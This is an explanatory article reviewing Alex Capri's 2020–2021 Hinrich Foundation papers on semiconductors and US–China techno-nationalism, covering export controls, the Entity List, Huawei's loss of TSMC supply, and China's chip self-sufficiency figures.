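# Hinrich Foundation reports on semiconductors in the US–China technology war

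## The foundation, its author and how chips are made

The Hinrich Foundation is an Asia-based philanthropic organisation that funds research and teaching on international trade. In 2020 and 2021 it published a group of papers on semiconductors, the chips inside phones, cars, servers and weapons, and their role in the US–China rivalry. Alex Capri, a research fellow at the foundation, wrote them. He mainly argues that both governments now treat chipmaking as a matter of national power, and that companies which spent decades spreading their work across borders for efficiency will have to divide some of it along political lines.

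### The papers and the people behind them

The series began on 17 January 2020 with Capri's *Semiconductors at the Heart of the US-China Tech War* (2020), a primer of almost ninety pages. On 4 June the Hinrich Foundation added a supplement, Capri's *Strategic US-China decoupling in the tech sector* (2020), which takes the Chinese telecoms company Huawei as its main case. Two sequels, which the foundation counts as the second and third parts of the series, followed in June 2021. Capri's *Techno-nationalism via semiconductors* (2021), dated 15 June, covers American attempts to bring chip factories home. *China's microchip ambitions*, dated 22 June, covers China's efforts to catch up. Another 2020 paper by Capri, which the foundation describes in its podcast *The rise of techno-nationalism*, concerns the wider innovation race between the two countries.

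Merle A. Hinrich set up the foundation in 2012. According to *Founded and led by a global trade entrepreneur and innovator*, the foundation's account of his career, he grew up in rural Nebraska, studied foreign trade on a scholarship and in 1970 launched Asian Sources (now Global Sources), a Hong Kong media group that put Western buyers in touch with Asian manufacturers. The Hinrich Foundation is an endowed not-for-profit whose stated purpose is to advance "mutually beneficial and sustainable global trade". Its mission includes opposing protectionism and the use of trade as a weapon. In a statement of beliefs, *Our focus*, it calls tariffs, sanctions and non-tariff barriers detrimental to trade and international relations, but grants that governments may consider national security when they make trade policy. Both positions bear on export controls on chips, which restrict trade on national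 security grounds.

That helps to explain why a foundation that favours open trade paid for a study of restricted trade. In his foreword to the primer, Hinrich complained that governments pursuing long-term geopolitical aims had distorted competition among chip companies. He thought recent events threatened to break up production networks that had taken decades to build, which would waste their efficiencies, split common technical standards and slow innovation. He asked whether this might erode seventy years of gains from trade, and whether the Chinese Communist Party's style of industrial policy could spread to liberal democracies.

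Capri was less hostile on that last point than a reader of the foreword might expect. He reasoned that if Beijing's funding of key sectors had worked, the United States and its allies should consider borrowing some of its methods. But he also warned that companies protected from competition at home may fail when they compete abroad, as the Japanese electronics firm NEC did in mobile phones. In its notice on the primer, the foundation states that the views and recommendations are solely the author's responsibility.

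Capri came to chips through customs work. In *Techno-Nationalism*, the Brussels think tank ECIPE says he was a trade specialist at the US Treasury Department and the US Customs Service early in his career. From 2007 to 2012 he led the international trade and customs practice of the accounting firm KPMG in Asia Pacific, and when he wrote the papers he was teaching at the National University of Singapore. The primer reflects that career in its long passages on classification codes, licence exemptions and lawful ways for a company to arrange its supply chain to stay outside American rules. He also earned part of his living advising companies on such matters. In June 2021 he was a senior adviser to a consultancy, BowerGroupAsia, which publicised his new paper in *Semiconductors, Supply Chains and Techno-Nationalism*. He has since written a book on the same theme, which he discussed in ECIPE's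 *GEP Episode 112 Transcript* (2025).

For the primer, Capri reviewed published literature and company documents, interviewed managers at semiconductor companies and sent questionnaires to organisations in the industry. He does not say how many interviews he held or how many replies he received. He uses the interviews mainly to report that people in Silicon Valley wanted Washington to provide more money for research and education, with few conditions attached. He takes most of his figures from compilations by others, especially the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American industry's trade body, and the forecasting firm Stratfor. The reference list also includes Wikipedia and a Quora question. The primer is a practitioner's synthesis and is strongest on how export rules work inside a company. The reliability of its market statistics depends on the sources he took them from.

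### What Capri means by techno-nationalism

Capri defines techno-nationalism as a set of "mercantilist-like policies" that tie technological innovation and enterprise directly to a nation's security, prosperity and social stability. Mercantilism is the old European doctrine that a state should manage trade to gain wealth and power at its rivals' expense. Under techno-nationalism, a government justifies interfering in markets as protection against hostile or opportunistic foreign states or companies. It seeks a global lead in technology that it can use for geopolitical advantage.

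Techno-nationalism differs from ordinary industrial policy because it aims for geopolitical advantage. Capri compares it with the case of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments subsidised to win market share. Their trading partners did not regard Airbus as a threat to the international order. Officials in Washington and elsewhere did see such a threat in Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for ten advanced industries, because they believed the Communist Party wanted power as well as sales. The distinction therefore depends on judging a government's motives, which Washington and Beijing dispute.

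Capri's description of techno-nationalism also changes over time. In January 2020 it is both a strain of thought and a set of policies. By that June it is a set of behaviours, and a year later it is a "neo-mercantilist mindset". A researcher can count subsidies, licence refusals and blocked takeovers, but has no comparable way to measure a mindset. The term, which Capri applies to both the US and Chinese governments, works well as a label for what they do but less well as an explanation of why they do it.

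### How a chip is made

A semiconductor is a material, usually silicon, that conducts electricity better than an insulator and worse than a metal. A typical chip, or integrated circuit, packs many transistors (tiny electrical switches) onto a small piece of semiconductor. Capri divides the value chain, the sequence of steps from laboratory to finished product, into four stages: research and development, design, manufacturing, and finally assembly, testing and packaging.

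Research yields new materials, transistor structures and production methods, often years before anyone can sell a product that uses them. Companies do much of this research themselves, and some takes place in shared institutes such as Imec in Belgium and ITRI in Taiwan.

In the design stage, engineers decide what a chip must do and turn that into a layout of circuits. An advanced processor has billions of transistors, far too many to draw by hand, so engineers rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. These programs convert a description of the chip's functions into a physical layout, simulate the chip's behaviour and search for errors before manufacture. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from firms such as Arm in Britain.

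Fabrication begins when a supplier slices an ingot, a cylinder of very pure silicon, into thin discs called wafers. Inside the factory, or fab, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive polymer, and projects a pattern onto it in a process called lithography. A chemical developer then washes away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch or add material where the surface is bare. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times to build the circuit in layers. Finer patterns require shorter wavelengths of light, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to Capri, a highly automated fab costs at least $10 billion.

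Engineers call each generation of the manufacturing process a node and label it in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A smaller number means that more transistors fit into the same area, which usually makes a chip faster and reduces the power it needs. When the primer appeared, 7 nanometres was the most advanced node in large-scale production. The labels once matched a measurable length on the chip, but they are now closer to model names. Capri treats them as literal sizes. In a list of factory projects in China, he mentions chips of 200 and 300 nanometres, but these numbers are evidently wafer diameters in millimetres. His comparisons between nodes are valid only as a ranking of generations.

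After fabrication, a plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies, then mounts each one in a protective package with electrical connections and tests it. Capri borrows an example from the SIA to show how far a standard chip may travel. Researchers in the United States develop it. A supplier in Japan, Taiwan, the Philippines or South Korea cuts the silicon into wafers, which go to the United States for processing and cutting into dies. The dies travel to Indonesia for assembly and testing. The finished chip passes through a distribution centre to China, where a manufacturer builds it into a product for customers around the world. Capri writes that some chips are imported and exported dozens of times before they reach a finished product.

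Few companies do all of this. An integrated manufacturer such as Intel designs its chips and makes them in its own fabs. A fabless company designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon was a fabless company, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) was its foundry. Companies divide the work this way because of the cost of a fab, which the designer avoids and the foundry spreads over many customers. In 2018 TSMC made 10,436 different products for 481 customers. Capri expected costs to keep rising with each node, pushing companies into even narrower specialities.

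The primer groups makers of design software with fabless companies. A chart in the first sequel puts them in their own group, next to makers of factory equipment, and lists the leading firms' 2019 revenue.

| Type of company | What it sells | Examples, with 2019 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Programs for laying out and checking chips | Synopsys ($3.4 billion), Cadence ($2.3 billion) |
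| Equipment | Machines for making and inspecting chips | Applied Materials ($14.9 billion), ASML ($13.2 billion) |
| Fabless | Chips of its own design, made by a foundry | Qualcomm ($19.6 billion), Nvidia ($10.6 billion) |
| Foundry | Manufacturing for other companies | TSMC ($34.6 billion), China's SMIC ($3.1 billion) |
| Integrated manufacturer | Chips that it both designs and makes | Intel ($72 billion), Samsung's chip business ($55.7 billion) |

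A company's size is a poor guide to its leverage in the chip industry. Synopsys and Cadence together earned less than a tenth of what Intel did, but by Capri's figures, they and one other American firm held 90% of the market for their kind of tool. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that they can halt a buyer's production by refusing to sell.

Value is also spread unevenly along the chain. A Stratfor chart that Capri reproduces assigns 45% of it to design, 45% to fabrication and 10% to assembly and testing. The SIA similarly estimates that design and manufacturing account for about 90% of a chip's value. China's industry was heavily concentrated in assembly and testing, and subsidiaries of American companies ran many of the plants. But China did not control this step. In the same chart, Taiwanese firms hold 54% of contract assembly and testing, and Chinese firms hold 12%.

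A country in this position keeps little of what customers pay for a chip. It also has nothing to package unless someone sends it finished dies, so skill in assembly offers no protection when foreign fabs stop supplying them. The leading American, European, Japanese and South Korean companies had deliberately kept research and critical manufacturing close to home and placed the lower-value work elsewhere. Beijing responded by spending heavily on the earlier stages. At a 2020 journalists' briefing funded by the Hinrich Foundation, Capri called this "more a plan to catch up" than a plan to dominate. The National Press Foundation summarised the briefing in *U.S.-China Battle for Geopolitical Dominance in Tech*.

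### Export licences and the Entity List

Washington exercises its power over the chain largely through licences. Under an export control, Capri explains, a seller may need a government licence before sending an item abroad, but the control does not in itself forbid the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Many are "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military uses. Each listed item falls under a five-character code (3C002 for photoresists), and whether a licence is needed depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the intended use. Capri wrote in 2020 that officials granted the vast majority of applications. Even so, the requirement brought delay, compliance costs and legal risk, and it could make a long-standing American supplier look unreliable.

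The bureau's Entity List names foreign companies, universities, research institutes and individuals to which nobody may sell controlled American items without a licence. Being listed also changes the odds that a licence will be approved. When the bureau added Huawei in May 2019, officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. They can also limit that presumption to certain items. The bureau added SMIC, China's leading foundry, in December 2020. According to Capri, the presumption of denial then covered items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, while officials judged other sales case by case.

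A company on the Entity List can still buy whatever officials license, though Capri sometimes writes as if listing barred all business with it. The Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals does bar all business, even a simple payment. How much an Entity List listing hurts a company depends on current licensing policy and on how far American law reaches goods made in other countries. That reach depends on the goods' share of American content under the de minimis rule, and on the American technology used to make them under the foreign direct product rule.

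## January 2020: where China depended on foreign technology

Washington's licensing rules give it power over a Chinese company only if that company needs American technology and cannot find a substitute. In his January 2020 primer, Capri concluded that China relied almost entirely on American and other foreign firms for its integrated circuits. He valued China's 2018 imports of chip technology at $300 billion, more than the country spent on imported oil. China's biggest export industries used these chips. Its factories made 90% of the world's smartphones and 65% of the world's personal computers, so foreign buyers of these devices accounted for much of China's demand for chips.

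### How to calculate self-sufficiency

A country's self-sufficiency in chips is the value of its domestic production divided by the value of its market. Capri puts 2018 production in China at $23.8 billion and the Chinese market at $154.4 billion, which gives 15.4%. But foreign-owned factories made most of these chips. By Capri's count, Chinese-owned firms produced only $4.7 billion, or 3% of the market. The lower figure is a better guide to how China would fare under sanctions, because a foreign owner may have to obey foreign export rules even at a plant in China.

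Elsewhere in the primer, Capri writes that China makes 16% of its chips and that Chinese companies make half of those. This does not fit his other figures, since $4.7 billion is only a fifth of $23.8 billion. *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in January 2019, contains almost the same statement. The one-half figure would make more sense as a share of factory capacity. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Khan (2021) estimates that foreign companies owned more than 40% of chipmaking capacity in China. Chinese firms could have held about half the capacity but earned far less than half the revenue, because they made older and cheaper chips.

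The $4.7 billion also looks too low. Capri seems to have added only SMIC's $3.2 billion and the $1.5 billion of Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, leaving out the $1.8 billion that his chart of chip production in China groups under "other". Including it gives $6.5 billion, or 4.2% of the market, which matches the estimate in *Can We Believe The Hype About China's Domestic IC Production Plans?* (2019), by the market research firm IC Insights. Even on this count, Chinese-owned firms together produced less in China than South Korea's SK Hynix, which made $9.1 billion of chips there.

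The $300 billion import total is almost twice the size of the $154 billion market. It probably overstates what Chinese factories used, because customs officials count a chip each time it enters the country. The production figures understate China's contribution. They count a foundry's revenue, which is what it charges for manufacturing, and this is less than the price at which its customer sells the chip. When IC Insights added a markup to correct for this, its forecast for factories in China rose from 8.4% of the world chip market in 2023 to about 10%. The production figures also exclude chips that Chinese companies design but pay Taiwanese foundries to make.

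IC Insights continued the series. Two trade articles, Evertiq's *China falls far short of its "Made-in-China 2025" goal* and van Gerven's *China still falls far short of homegrown IC production targets*, report its later estimates. The most recent figure is a forecast from TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025*.

| Year and source | Chinese market | Made in China | Made by Chinese-owned firms |
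|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Capri | $154.4 billion | $23.8 billion (15.4%) | $4.7 billion (3.0%) |
| 2018, IC Insights | $155 billion | $24.0 billion (15.5%) | $6.5 billion (4.2%) |
| 2019, Evertiq | $124.6 billion | $19.5 billion (15.7%) | $7.6 billion (6.1%) |
| 2021, van Gerven | $186 billion | $31.2 billion (16.8%) | about $12.3 billion (6.6%) |
| 2025, TechInsights | $183.0 billion | $33.6 billion (18.4%) | no figure |

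By this measure, China's self-sufficiency rose by only three percentage points in seven years. Chinese-owned firms' share grew faster, but more than half of their gain in 2019 came from a lower estimate of the market's size rather than from higher output.

### Design software and the Huawei P30

These percentages count all chips and suppliers alike. A country could import most of its chips and still be fairly safe if it had many suppliers. Capri's case studies cover the steps in chip production where China had few.

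One of them is the P30, a smartphone Huawei launched in 2019. Skyworks and Qorvo supplied its radio chips, Micron supplied memory, and Google supplied the Android operating system. Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon designed the main processor with software from the American suppliers Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics. After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the company claimed to have removed all American technology from the phone, so Capri's table marks all seven suppliers as "Replaced/Changed".

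Huawei's claim is easier to believe for the parts than for the software. SK Hynix already supplied memory for the P30, and Japan's Murata supplied one of the phone's radio components. But nobody can tell from opening a handset whether its maker has stopped using a design program, and HiSilicon would need such programs again for its next processor. Capri is inconsistent on this point, since he writes a few pages later that Huawei "remains highly dependent on a broad range of American technology companies".

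CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory, supports the less optimistic reading. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using industry data from around 2021, gives American firms 96% of the market for design software. American firms also held 52% of the market for core intellectual property (ready-made circuit designs) and Arm held another 43%, which left Huawei with almost no alternative suppliers in either market.

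Even so, Lin doubts that the United States could control chip design for long. Software and licensed designs are easier to transfer and use than factory machines. China had already used them to build a substantial design industry. By Capri's figures, Chinese companies' share of worldwide fabless sales rose from 5% in 2010 to 11% in 2017. Khan recommended controlling factory equipment first, with limits on software for Chinese chip designers as a backup. The American lead has since narrowed only slowly, according to CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. American design software was still valuable enough to bargain with in July 2025, when Washington lifted restrictions on selling it to China in return for looser Chinese controls on materials such as gallium, according to Electronics360.

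### Lithography and SMIC's missing machine

SMIC wanted to buy an EUV lithography machine from ASML. Each one cost about $150 million. Under American pressure, the Dutch authorities delayed the export licence. Capri predicted that blocking the sale would thwart SMIC's ambition to make the most advanced chips.

The case also interested Capri because Washington was controlling a European product. Export controls on dual-use goods usually follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary framework with 42 member countries. Capri saw the United States moving towards separate deals with the few governments that mattered for chips, and feared this would undermine Wassenaar as bilateral trade agreements can undermine the World Trade Organization.

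He overstated how much the lack of an EUV machine explained SMIC's difficulties. He wrote that without one SMIC would keep struggling to make good chips in commercial quantities, but SMIC was then having trouble at the 28-nanometre node, which does not require EUV. Lin explains that manufacturers can make 28-nanometre chips with an older machine, the argon fluoride immersion scanner, which uses deep ultraviolet light. SMIC reportedly went on to use deep ultraviolet equipment to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones. Lacking an EUV machine made advanced production harder for SMIC, but still possible.

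Researchers who wanted tighter controls therefore looked beyond EUV. Three months after the primer, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that China could succeed in advanced chipmaking only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it equipment. They thought that if all three refused, China would find it nearly impossible to develop or even maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future. Khan later proposed a presumption of denial for both EUV machines and the older immersion scanners, which would have restricted production that Capri's single chokepoint did not affect.

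Capri also paid too little attention to Japan's equipment makers, describing the Japanese industry mainly as a specialist in research and materials. By Lin's figures, two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, held 96% of the market for the machines that coat wafers with photoresist, and Nikon was ASML's only rival in immersion scanners. A new Chinese fab needed these machines, and it also needed several kinds of thin-film deposition equipment that American companies dominated.

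Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, had already shut down production in March 2019 after American restrictions cut it off from critical materials and technology. Capri mentions this in a single sentence, though it is the primer's clearest example of a chokepoint halting a factory.

Chinese companies have since replaced some foreign equipment. In July 2025, CSET found that toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC had gained significant market share over five years. Foreign lithography equipment has been harder to replace. In CSET's *China lags in chip lithography influential DC think tank says*, two of the centre's analysts still call lithography "the critical chokepoint", with Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment far behind ASML and Nikon.

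### Why HiSilicon needed TSMC

Huawei's processors showed how far Chinese chip design had come, but Huawei had no factory to make them. Its chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, had designed a 7-nanometre smartphone processor that Capri considered comparable to Apple's. HiSilicon also competed with Qualcomm in chips for 5G, the new generation of mobile networks. But it relied on designs licensed from Arm and paid TSMC in Taiwan to make the chips.

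No company in China could take TSMC's place. SMIC was still struggling with low yields on its 28-nanometre chips, meaning too few of the chips on each wafer worked. Capri judged that SMIC lacked the intellectual property, processes and know-how to improve. China already had more 28-nanometre capacity than it needed, so building more factories of that kind would not have helped HiSilicon.

This account was soon out of date. A year later, Khan found that China was making a small number of 14-nanometre chips, but he placed that process three generations and six years behind the 5-nanometre chips that were then the most advanced. SMIC had improved but still could not make the chips HiSilicon designed.

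Money alone was unlikely to close the gap quickly. In 2019 TSMC raised its planned capital spending for the year to $14–15 billion. Khan estimates that Beijing gave its whole chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. Of an initial $12.7 billion, 65% went to fabs, which would need foreign machines, and 17% went to chip designers. Equipment and materials together received only 8%.

### TSMC between Washington and Beijing

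Huawei accounted for 11% of TSMC's sales in 2018, while American companies, including Apple, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, accounted for more than 60%. If TSMC had to choose, it could lose Huawei far more easily than it could lose its American customers.

TSMC also relied on two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, for much of its manufacturing equipment, and some of the chip designs that American customers sent to Taiwan were subject to export controls. The equipment and designs could usually enter Taiwan without individual licences because Washington placed it in "Group B", a set of countries that enjoy a broad exception. Removing Taiwan from the group would have given Washington a way to stop TSMC's work for Huawei.

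Capri thought this unlikely except in extreme circumstances. Crippling TSMC would also have cut off supply to the American fabless companies that depended on it. He expected American officials to press Taiwan's politicians to restrict sales to Huawei instead. Within months Washington did target TSMC's sales to Huawei, but it did so by changing its own rules on goods made with American equipment. TSMC then stopped taking Huawei's orders.

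According to Capri, the Americans who wanted this break argued that it would slow the flow of technology and skilled people to Chinese state-backed companies. They also argued that it would reduce the risk of Chinese agents infiltrating TSMC's factories to steal secrets or tamper with chips bound for the United States. Meanwhile, Beijing was urging TSMC to move important operations to the mainland, and Washington was asking it to bring some to America. Capri added that American security experts had drawn up scenarios in which China acquired Taiwan's whole chip industry through "forced unification".

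### How controls encourage companies to avoid American parts

Unlike TSMC, many companies that sold to Huawei could reduce the American share of their products until American export rules no longer applied. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product needs a licence only if controlled American content exceeds 10% or 25% of its value, depending on the case.

Capri illustrates this with a British array of underwater microphones, towed behind a ship, that sells for $950 and contains a $250 American chip. The calculation is:

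250 ÷ 950 = 26.3%

This exceeds 25%, so the seller needs a licence to ship the array to Russia. Capri then supposes that the chip costs $200 and the array sells for $1,000:

200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%

The seller now needs no licence, although the array contains the same chip. Raising the array's price would have been enough on its own, because a $250 chip is exactly 25% of the price of a $1,000 product, which does not exceed the limit.

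Capri warns in a footnote that companies risk breaking the rule if they use arbitrary discounts or prices that independent parties would not agree on. To reduce the American content lawfully, a company has to make a real change, such as buying parts elsewhere or doing more of the work outside the United States. The US government can also change the threshold. At 10%, the second version of the array would need a licence too, unless its maker cut the American content to $100.

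Companies had another way around the restrictions, which Capri calls the second incorporation rule. Suppose a manufacturer outside the United States puts an American processor into a circuit board, and another foreign manufacturer puts that board into a laptop. If the board is a standalone product that the first company sells on the general market, the processor no longer counts as American content in the laptop. Huawei told its suppliers to use this rule. Because the rule came from official guidance rather than the regulations, Capri thought officials might withdraw it.

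He inferred from such cases that controls would push companies to remove American technology from their products, even when they had no quarrel with the United States. He called this "de-Americanization". He cited the precedent of American communications satellite makers, who responded to tighter controls in the 1980s and 1990s by moving key parts of their supply chains abroad. A later CSIS paper, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024), supports his view. It argues that broad American controls on chipmaking equipment greatly accelerated Chinese efforts to replace American tools with domestic ones or with tools from third countries.

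Capri's inference works best for products with several possible suppliers. A phone maker can buy memory from South Korea instead of Idaho, but only ASML sells EUV machines. A phone maker also gains nothing from removing American parts if officials regulate chips according to the equipment used to make them. Khan distinguished between products with one supplier and products with several when he advised the United States to avoid acting alone where other countries could supply the same goods. The distinction weakens over time because a refusal to sell gives Chinese companies a reason to develop their own version.

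### The forecasts of January 2020

Capri's main prediction was that the separation, or "decoupling", of "certain" American and Chinese chip supply chains had become inevitable. The primer appeared within days of the two countries' "phase one" trade agreement, but he did not expect tariff deals to change this. He told Bermingham that the trade deal and the technology war were in "parallel universes" (*US-China tech war to be 'defining issue of this century'*, *South China Morning Post*). He also did not think a new American president would reverse the trend.

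The word "certain" makes this a cautious forecast. Part of it had come true before Capri published it, because Huawei had already lost some American suppliers. He did not say which chains would survive, how long the process would take or what share of trade it would affect. His reasoning was more useful than the forecast. He argued that once officials in both capitals treated chips as a security matter, neither side could rely on the other again, even if sales resumed.

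He also predicted that controls would damage the American companies they were supposed to protect, because lost sales would leave less money for research and foreign competitors would take the customers. He noted that Qualcomm earned 67% of its revenue in China, Micron 57% and Broadcom 49%. Broadcom cut its 2019 revenue forecast by $2 billion, partly because of the Huawei ban, while Samsung sold more chips to Huawei and other Chinese companies. American chip companies spent $32.7 billion on research in 2018, more than twice as much as their European competitors, and paid for much of it from such sales.

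These percentages exaggerate the risk, however. A chip that Qualcomm ships to a factory in China may end up in a phone that a non-Chinese company sells in Europe or America. If that factory moved to Vietnam, Qualcomm could still sell the chip. Khan also suggested that the American government could partly offset the loss of research money by funding more research in the sectors that controls affected. He and Capri agreed that controls have drawbacks but differed on whether keeping China dependent justified them.

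Finally, Capri warned that companies protected at home may fail abroad, a pattern called "Galapagos syndrome" after the islands where species evolved in isolation. NEC dominated Japan's mobile phone market for decades, but it had built its business around Japanese phone standards and lacked the scale to compete elsewhere. Foreign Android phones then entered Japan, and NEC left the business in 2013. Capri thought the same could happen to chip companies if China and the West developed separate standards, and that foreign firms would lose economies of scale if they ran separate operations for China.

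The comparison with Japan has limits. By Capri's own figures, China's chip market was almost four times the size of Japan's, so a Chinese company could grow large without exporting. Huawei had received generous state support and still become the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. In memory chips, Capri feared China's effect on the world market, not its isolation from it. Yangtze Memory, which was state-backed and kept expanding despite heavy losses, planned to reach 5% of world output of NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones, by the end of 2020. ChangXin aimed for 3% in DRAM, the working memory of computers. Capri expected them to create a glut that would lower prices worldwide, which could happen only if their chips were good enough to compete with Samsung's and Micron's.

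## 2020 and 2021: Huawei loses its chip supplier and China's plans are judged

When the primer appeared, Huawei had been on the Entity List for eight months but could still get most of the chips it needed. The trade economist Chad Bown (2020) writes in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* that American companies now needed a licence to sell to Huawei, so Huawei bought from suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea instead. American exporters accounted for only 5% of China's chip imports. In July 2020 the SIA counted more than 50 critical chip components in a 5G radio network and found that only three might be hard to obtain outside the United States. The de minimis rule allowed foreign companies to sell Huawei chips that contained little American content.

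### The 2020 foreign direct product rule

Washington closed this route by regulating chips according to the tools used to make them. In an interim rule in the Federal Register (2020), effective on 15 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule by attaching a new "footnote 1" to Huawei's entries on the Entity List. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a chip with no American parts.

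Under the May rule, a foreign factory needed a licence to supply a chip if it knew the chip was going to Huawei, if Huawei had developed the design, and if essential equipment in the factory was a product of specified American technology or software. This equipment included testing machines and could come from a third country. The processors that TSMC made for HiSilicon met all these conditions. Reducing the American share of a chip's value no longer avoided the licence requirement.

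Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. On 17 August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed the condition that the chips be Huawei's designs. A foreign factory using such equipment now needed a licence whenever Huawei was a buyer, intermediary or end user, or would use the chip in its own products. The bureau also added 38 Huawei affiliates to the list. It kept the presumption of denial, but would judge applications case by case if the goods could support only networks older than 5G. It refused an industry association's request to exempt older technology, such as 28-nanometre chips.

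In June 2021 Capri described this change too broadly, writing that any American software or technology used in production would bring a chip under control, and that "any company on a restricted entity list would be effectively cut off". The rule applied only to companies with the footnote 1 designation, which meant Huawei and its listed affiliates. It specified sixteen categories of technology and software, and required a licence rather than banning sales outright. Capri had been more accurate in 2020, when he told Judy Lin of DIGITIMES, in *Techno-nationalism in US-China row*, that the rule stopped third parties from selling to Huawei and HiSilicon. In the same interview he called Alibaba vulnerable to being listed, but a year later he named it, apparently by mistake, among the companies already on the list.

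His broader wording does fit how TSMC behaved. *China's microchip ambitions* (Capri, 2021) reports that TSMC suspended orders from seven Chinese supercomputing organisations after Washington listed them in April 2021. The Huawei rule did not require this, so either another restriction applied or TSMC did not want to take the risk.

### TSMC stops supplying Huawei

TSMC stopped taking HiSilicon's orders after the May rule, but it could still deliver chips it had begun making before 15 May if it shipped them by 14 September. Capri writes that Huawei used this period to press TSMC for an additional 2 million 7-nanometre chips for its 5G base stations. But according to the news report he cites, Business Standard's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling chips needed for China 5G*, TSMC began increasing production of these chips in late 2019 and shipped roughly 2 million in total before the cutoff.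 The earlier date fits the rule better, because chips started after 15 May did not qualify. Huawei had prepared months before the rule existed, and its stockpile could supply Chinese network operators through at least 2021.

Huawei's phone business suffered sooner. By September 2020 the company had stopped producing its high-end Kirin processors. It could have used Qualcomm's standard chips if Washington allowed the sale, but Fortune (2020) reported that these would cost more and perform worse than Huawei's own designs. In November Huawei moved to sell its Honor phone brand, which Bown took as a sign that the controls were having some effect. But they did not work completely, as Huawei later used shell companies to obtain as many as two million TSMC-made components for AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

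Capri thought Huawei could escape the controls by making chips for electric cars, which need less advanced technology. This overlooks the bureau's refusal to exempt older chips, which meant that a factory using American-derived equipment needed a licence to make even a simple car chip for Huawei.

### The June 2020 paper on decoupling

Three weeks after the May rule, Capri published *Strategic US-China decoupling in the tech sector*. He uses "strategic decoupling" to mean separating supply chains in sensitive industries while other trade continues. He expected governments to bring some production home ("reshoring") and to keep the most sensitive work in protected locations for approved customers ("ring-fencing").

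Capri presents American policy as a reaction to Chinese state support. Huawei's annual revenue grew from about $20 billion in 2009 to $122 billion in 2019. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that the company received about $75 billion in state assistance, 17 times as much as its Finnish competitor Nokia. Chinese state banks also lent to Huawei's customers. In 2009, for example, Pakistan received an interest-free loan of $124 million for surveillance equipment on condition that Huawei got the contract without competition.

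The $75 billion figure includes $46 billion in loans and credit lines, which a borrower has to repay, so the subsidy in that portion is only the saving from cheaper credit. Critics of the estimate pointed out that the US company Cisco had received about $44 billion in defence contracts, grants and tax breaks since 2000. Capri himself credits Huawei for its research spending, engineers and long-term planning.

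Capri also blames American companies. They licensed older technology to Chinese partners and used the fees, at least $65 billion between 2009 and 2019, to develop their next products. Until 2019, Chinese law did not let them forbid licensees to improve the technology, and a licensee could patent even a small change as its own. Manufacturing moved to China at the same time. He concludes that this profitable business model helped create the companies' competitors.

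He predicted that subsidies would increasingly drive American policy, since Washington had published no conclusive evidence for its claims that Huawei's equipment was a cybersecurity risk. The August rule does not support this prediction, because the bureau justified the rule by citing national security, foreign policy and criminal charges against Huawei. He also wrote that American chip companies had already reached a "point of no return" with their Chinese customers, a stronger claim about the loss of trust than he had made in January.

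### Can chipmaking return to America?

If controls only bought time, the United States also had to rebuild its own chip industry. Capri reports in *Techno-nationalism via semiconductors* that the American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021. The SIA estimated that building and running a fab cost at least 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Capri attributes the shift to outsourcing and to incentives that Beijing's planners organised. His emphasis on Beijing is odd, because his chart shows Taiwan with 63% of world foundry revenue in 2020, South Korea with 18% and China with 6%.

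Capri's evidence for a recovery consists mostly of company announcements. TSMC planned a $12 billion fab in Arizona, Samsung a $17 billion fab in Texas and Intel two fabs in Arizona for $20 billion. In June 2021 the Senate approved $52 billion for the chip industry as part of a larger bill. Capri supports such subsidies but doubts they are big enough. He estimates, without giving a source, that $50 billion over five years would raise the American share only from 12% to about 15%. That gain is three percentage points of world capacity, or 12% of the share lost since 1990, but in his conclusion he mistakenly calls it 3% of the lost capacity.

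Staffing was another obstacle. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, doubted that the United States had enough skilled manufacturing workers. Capri adds that making 2-nanometre chips in Arizona would require TSMC to move many research engineers from Taiwan, which depends on the company for its security.

He is encouraged by SEMATECH, a research consortium that the government and 14 chip companies formed in 1987 to compete with Japan. He credits it with helping the American industry regain the lead and expand its manufacturing. But the decline from 37% to 12% came after SEMATECH began. Bown cites research showing that its members cut their combined research spending by about $300 million a year, apparently by not duplicating one another's work. SEMATECH is better evidence for public money making research more efficient than for it keeping factories in the country.

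Capri nonetheless concludes that chipmaking "looks set to return", provided that the government keeps funding it for much longer than five years.

### China's target for 2025

A week later, in *China's microchip ambitions*, Capri wrote that Chinese manufacturers accounted for 6% of chip sales in China in 2020 and foreign companies for 95%. The figures add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. He gave Beijing's self-sufficiency target for 2025 as 70%, although the primer had given 80%, and judged that reaching it "may be decades away".

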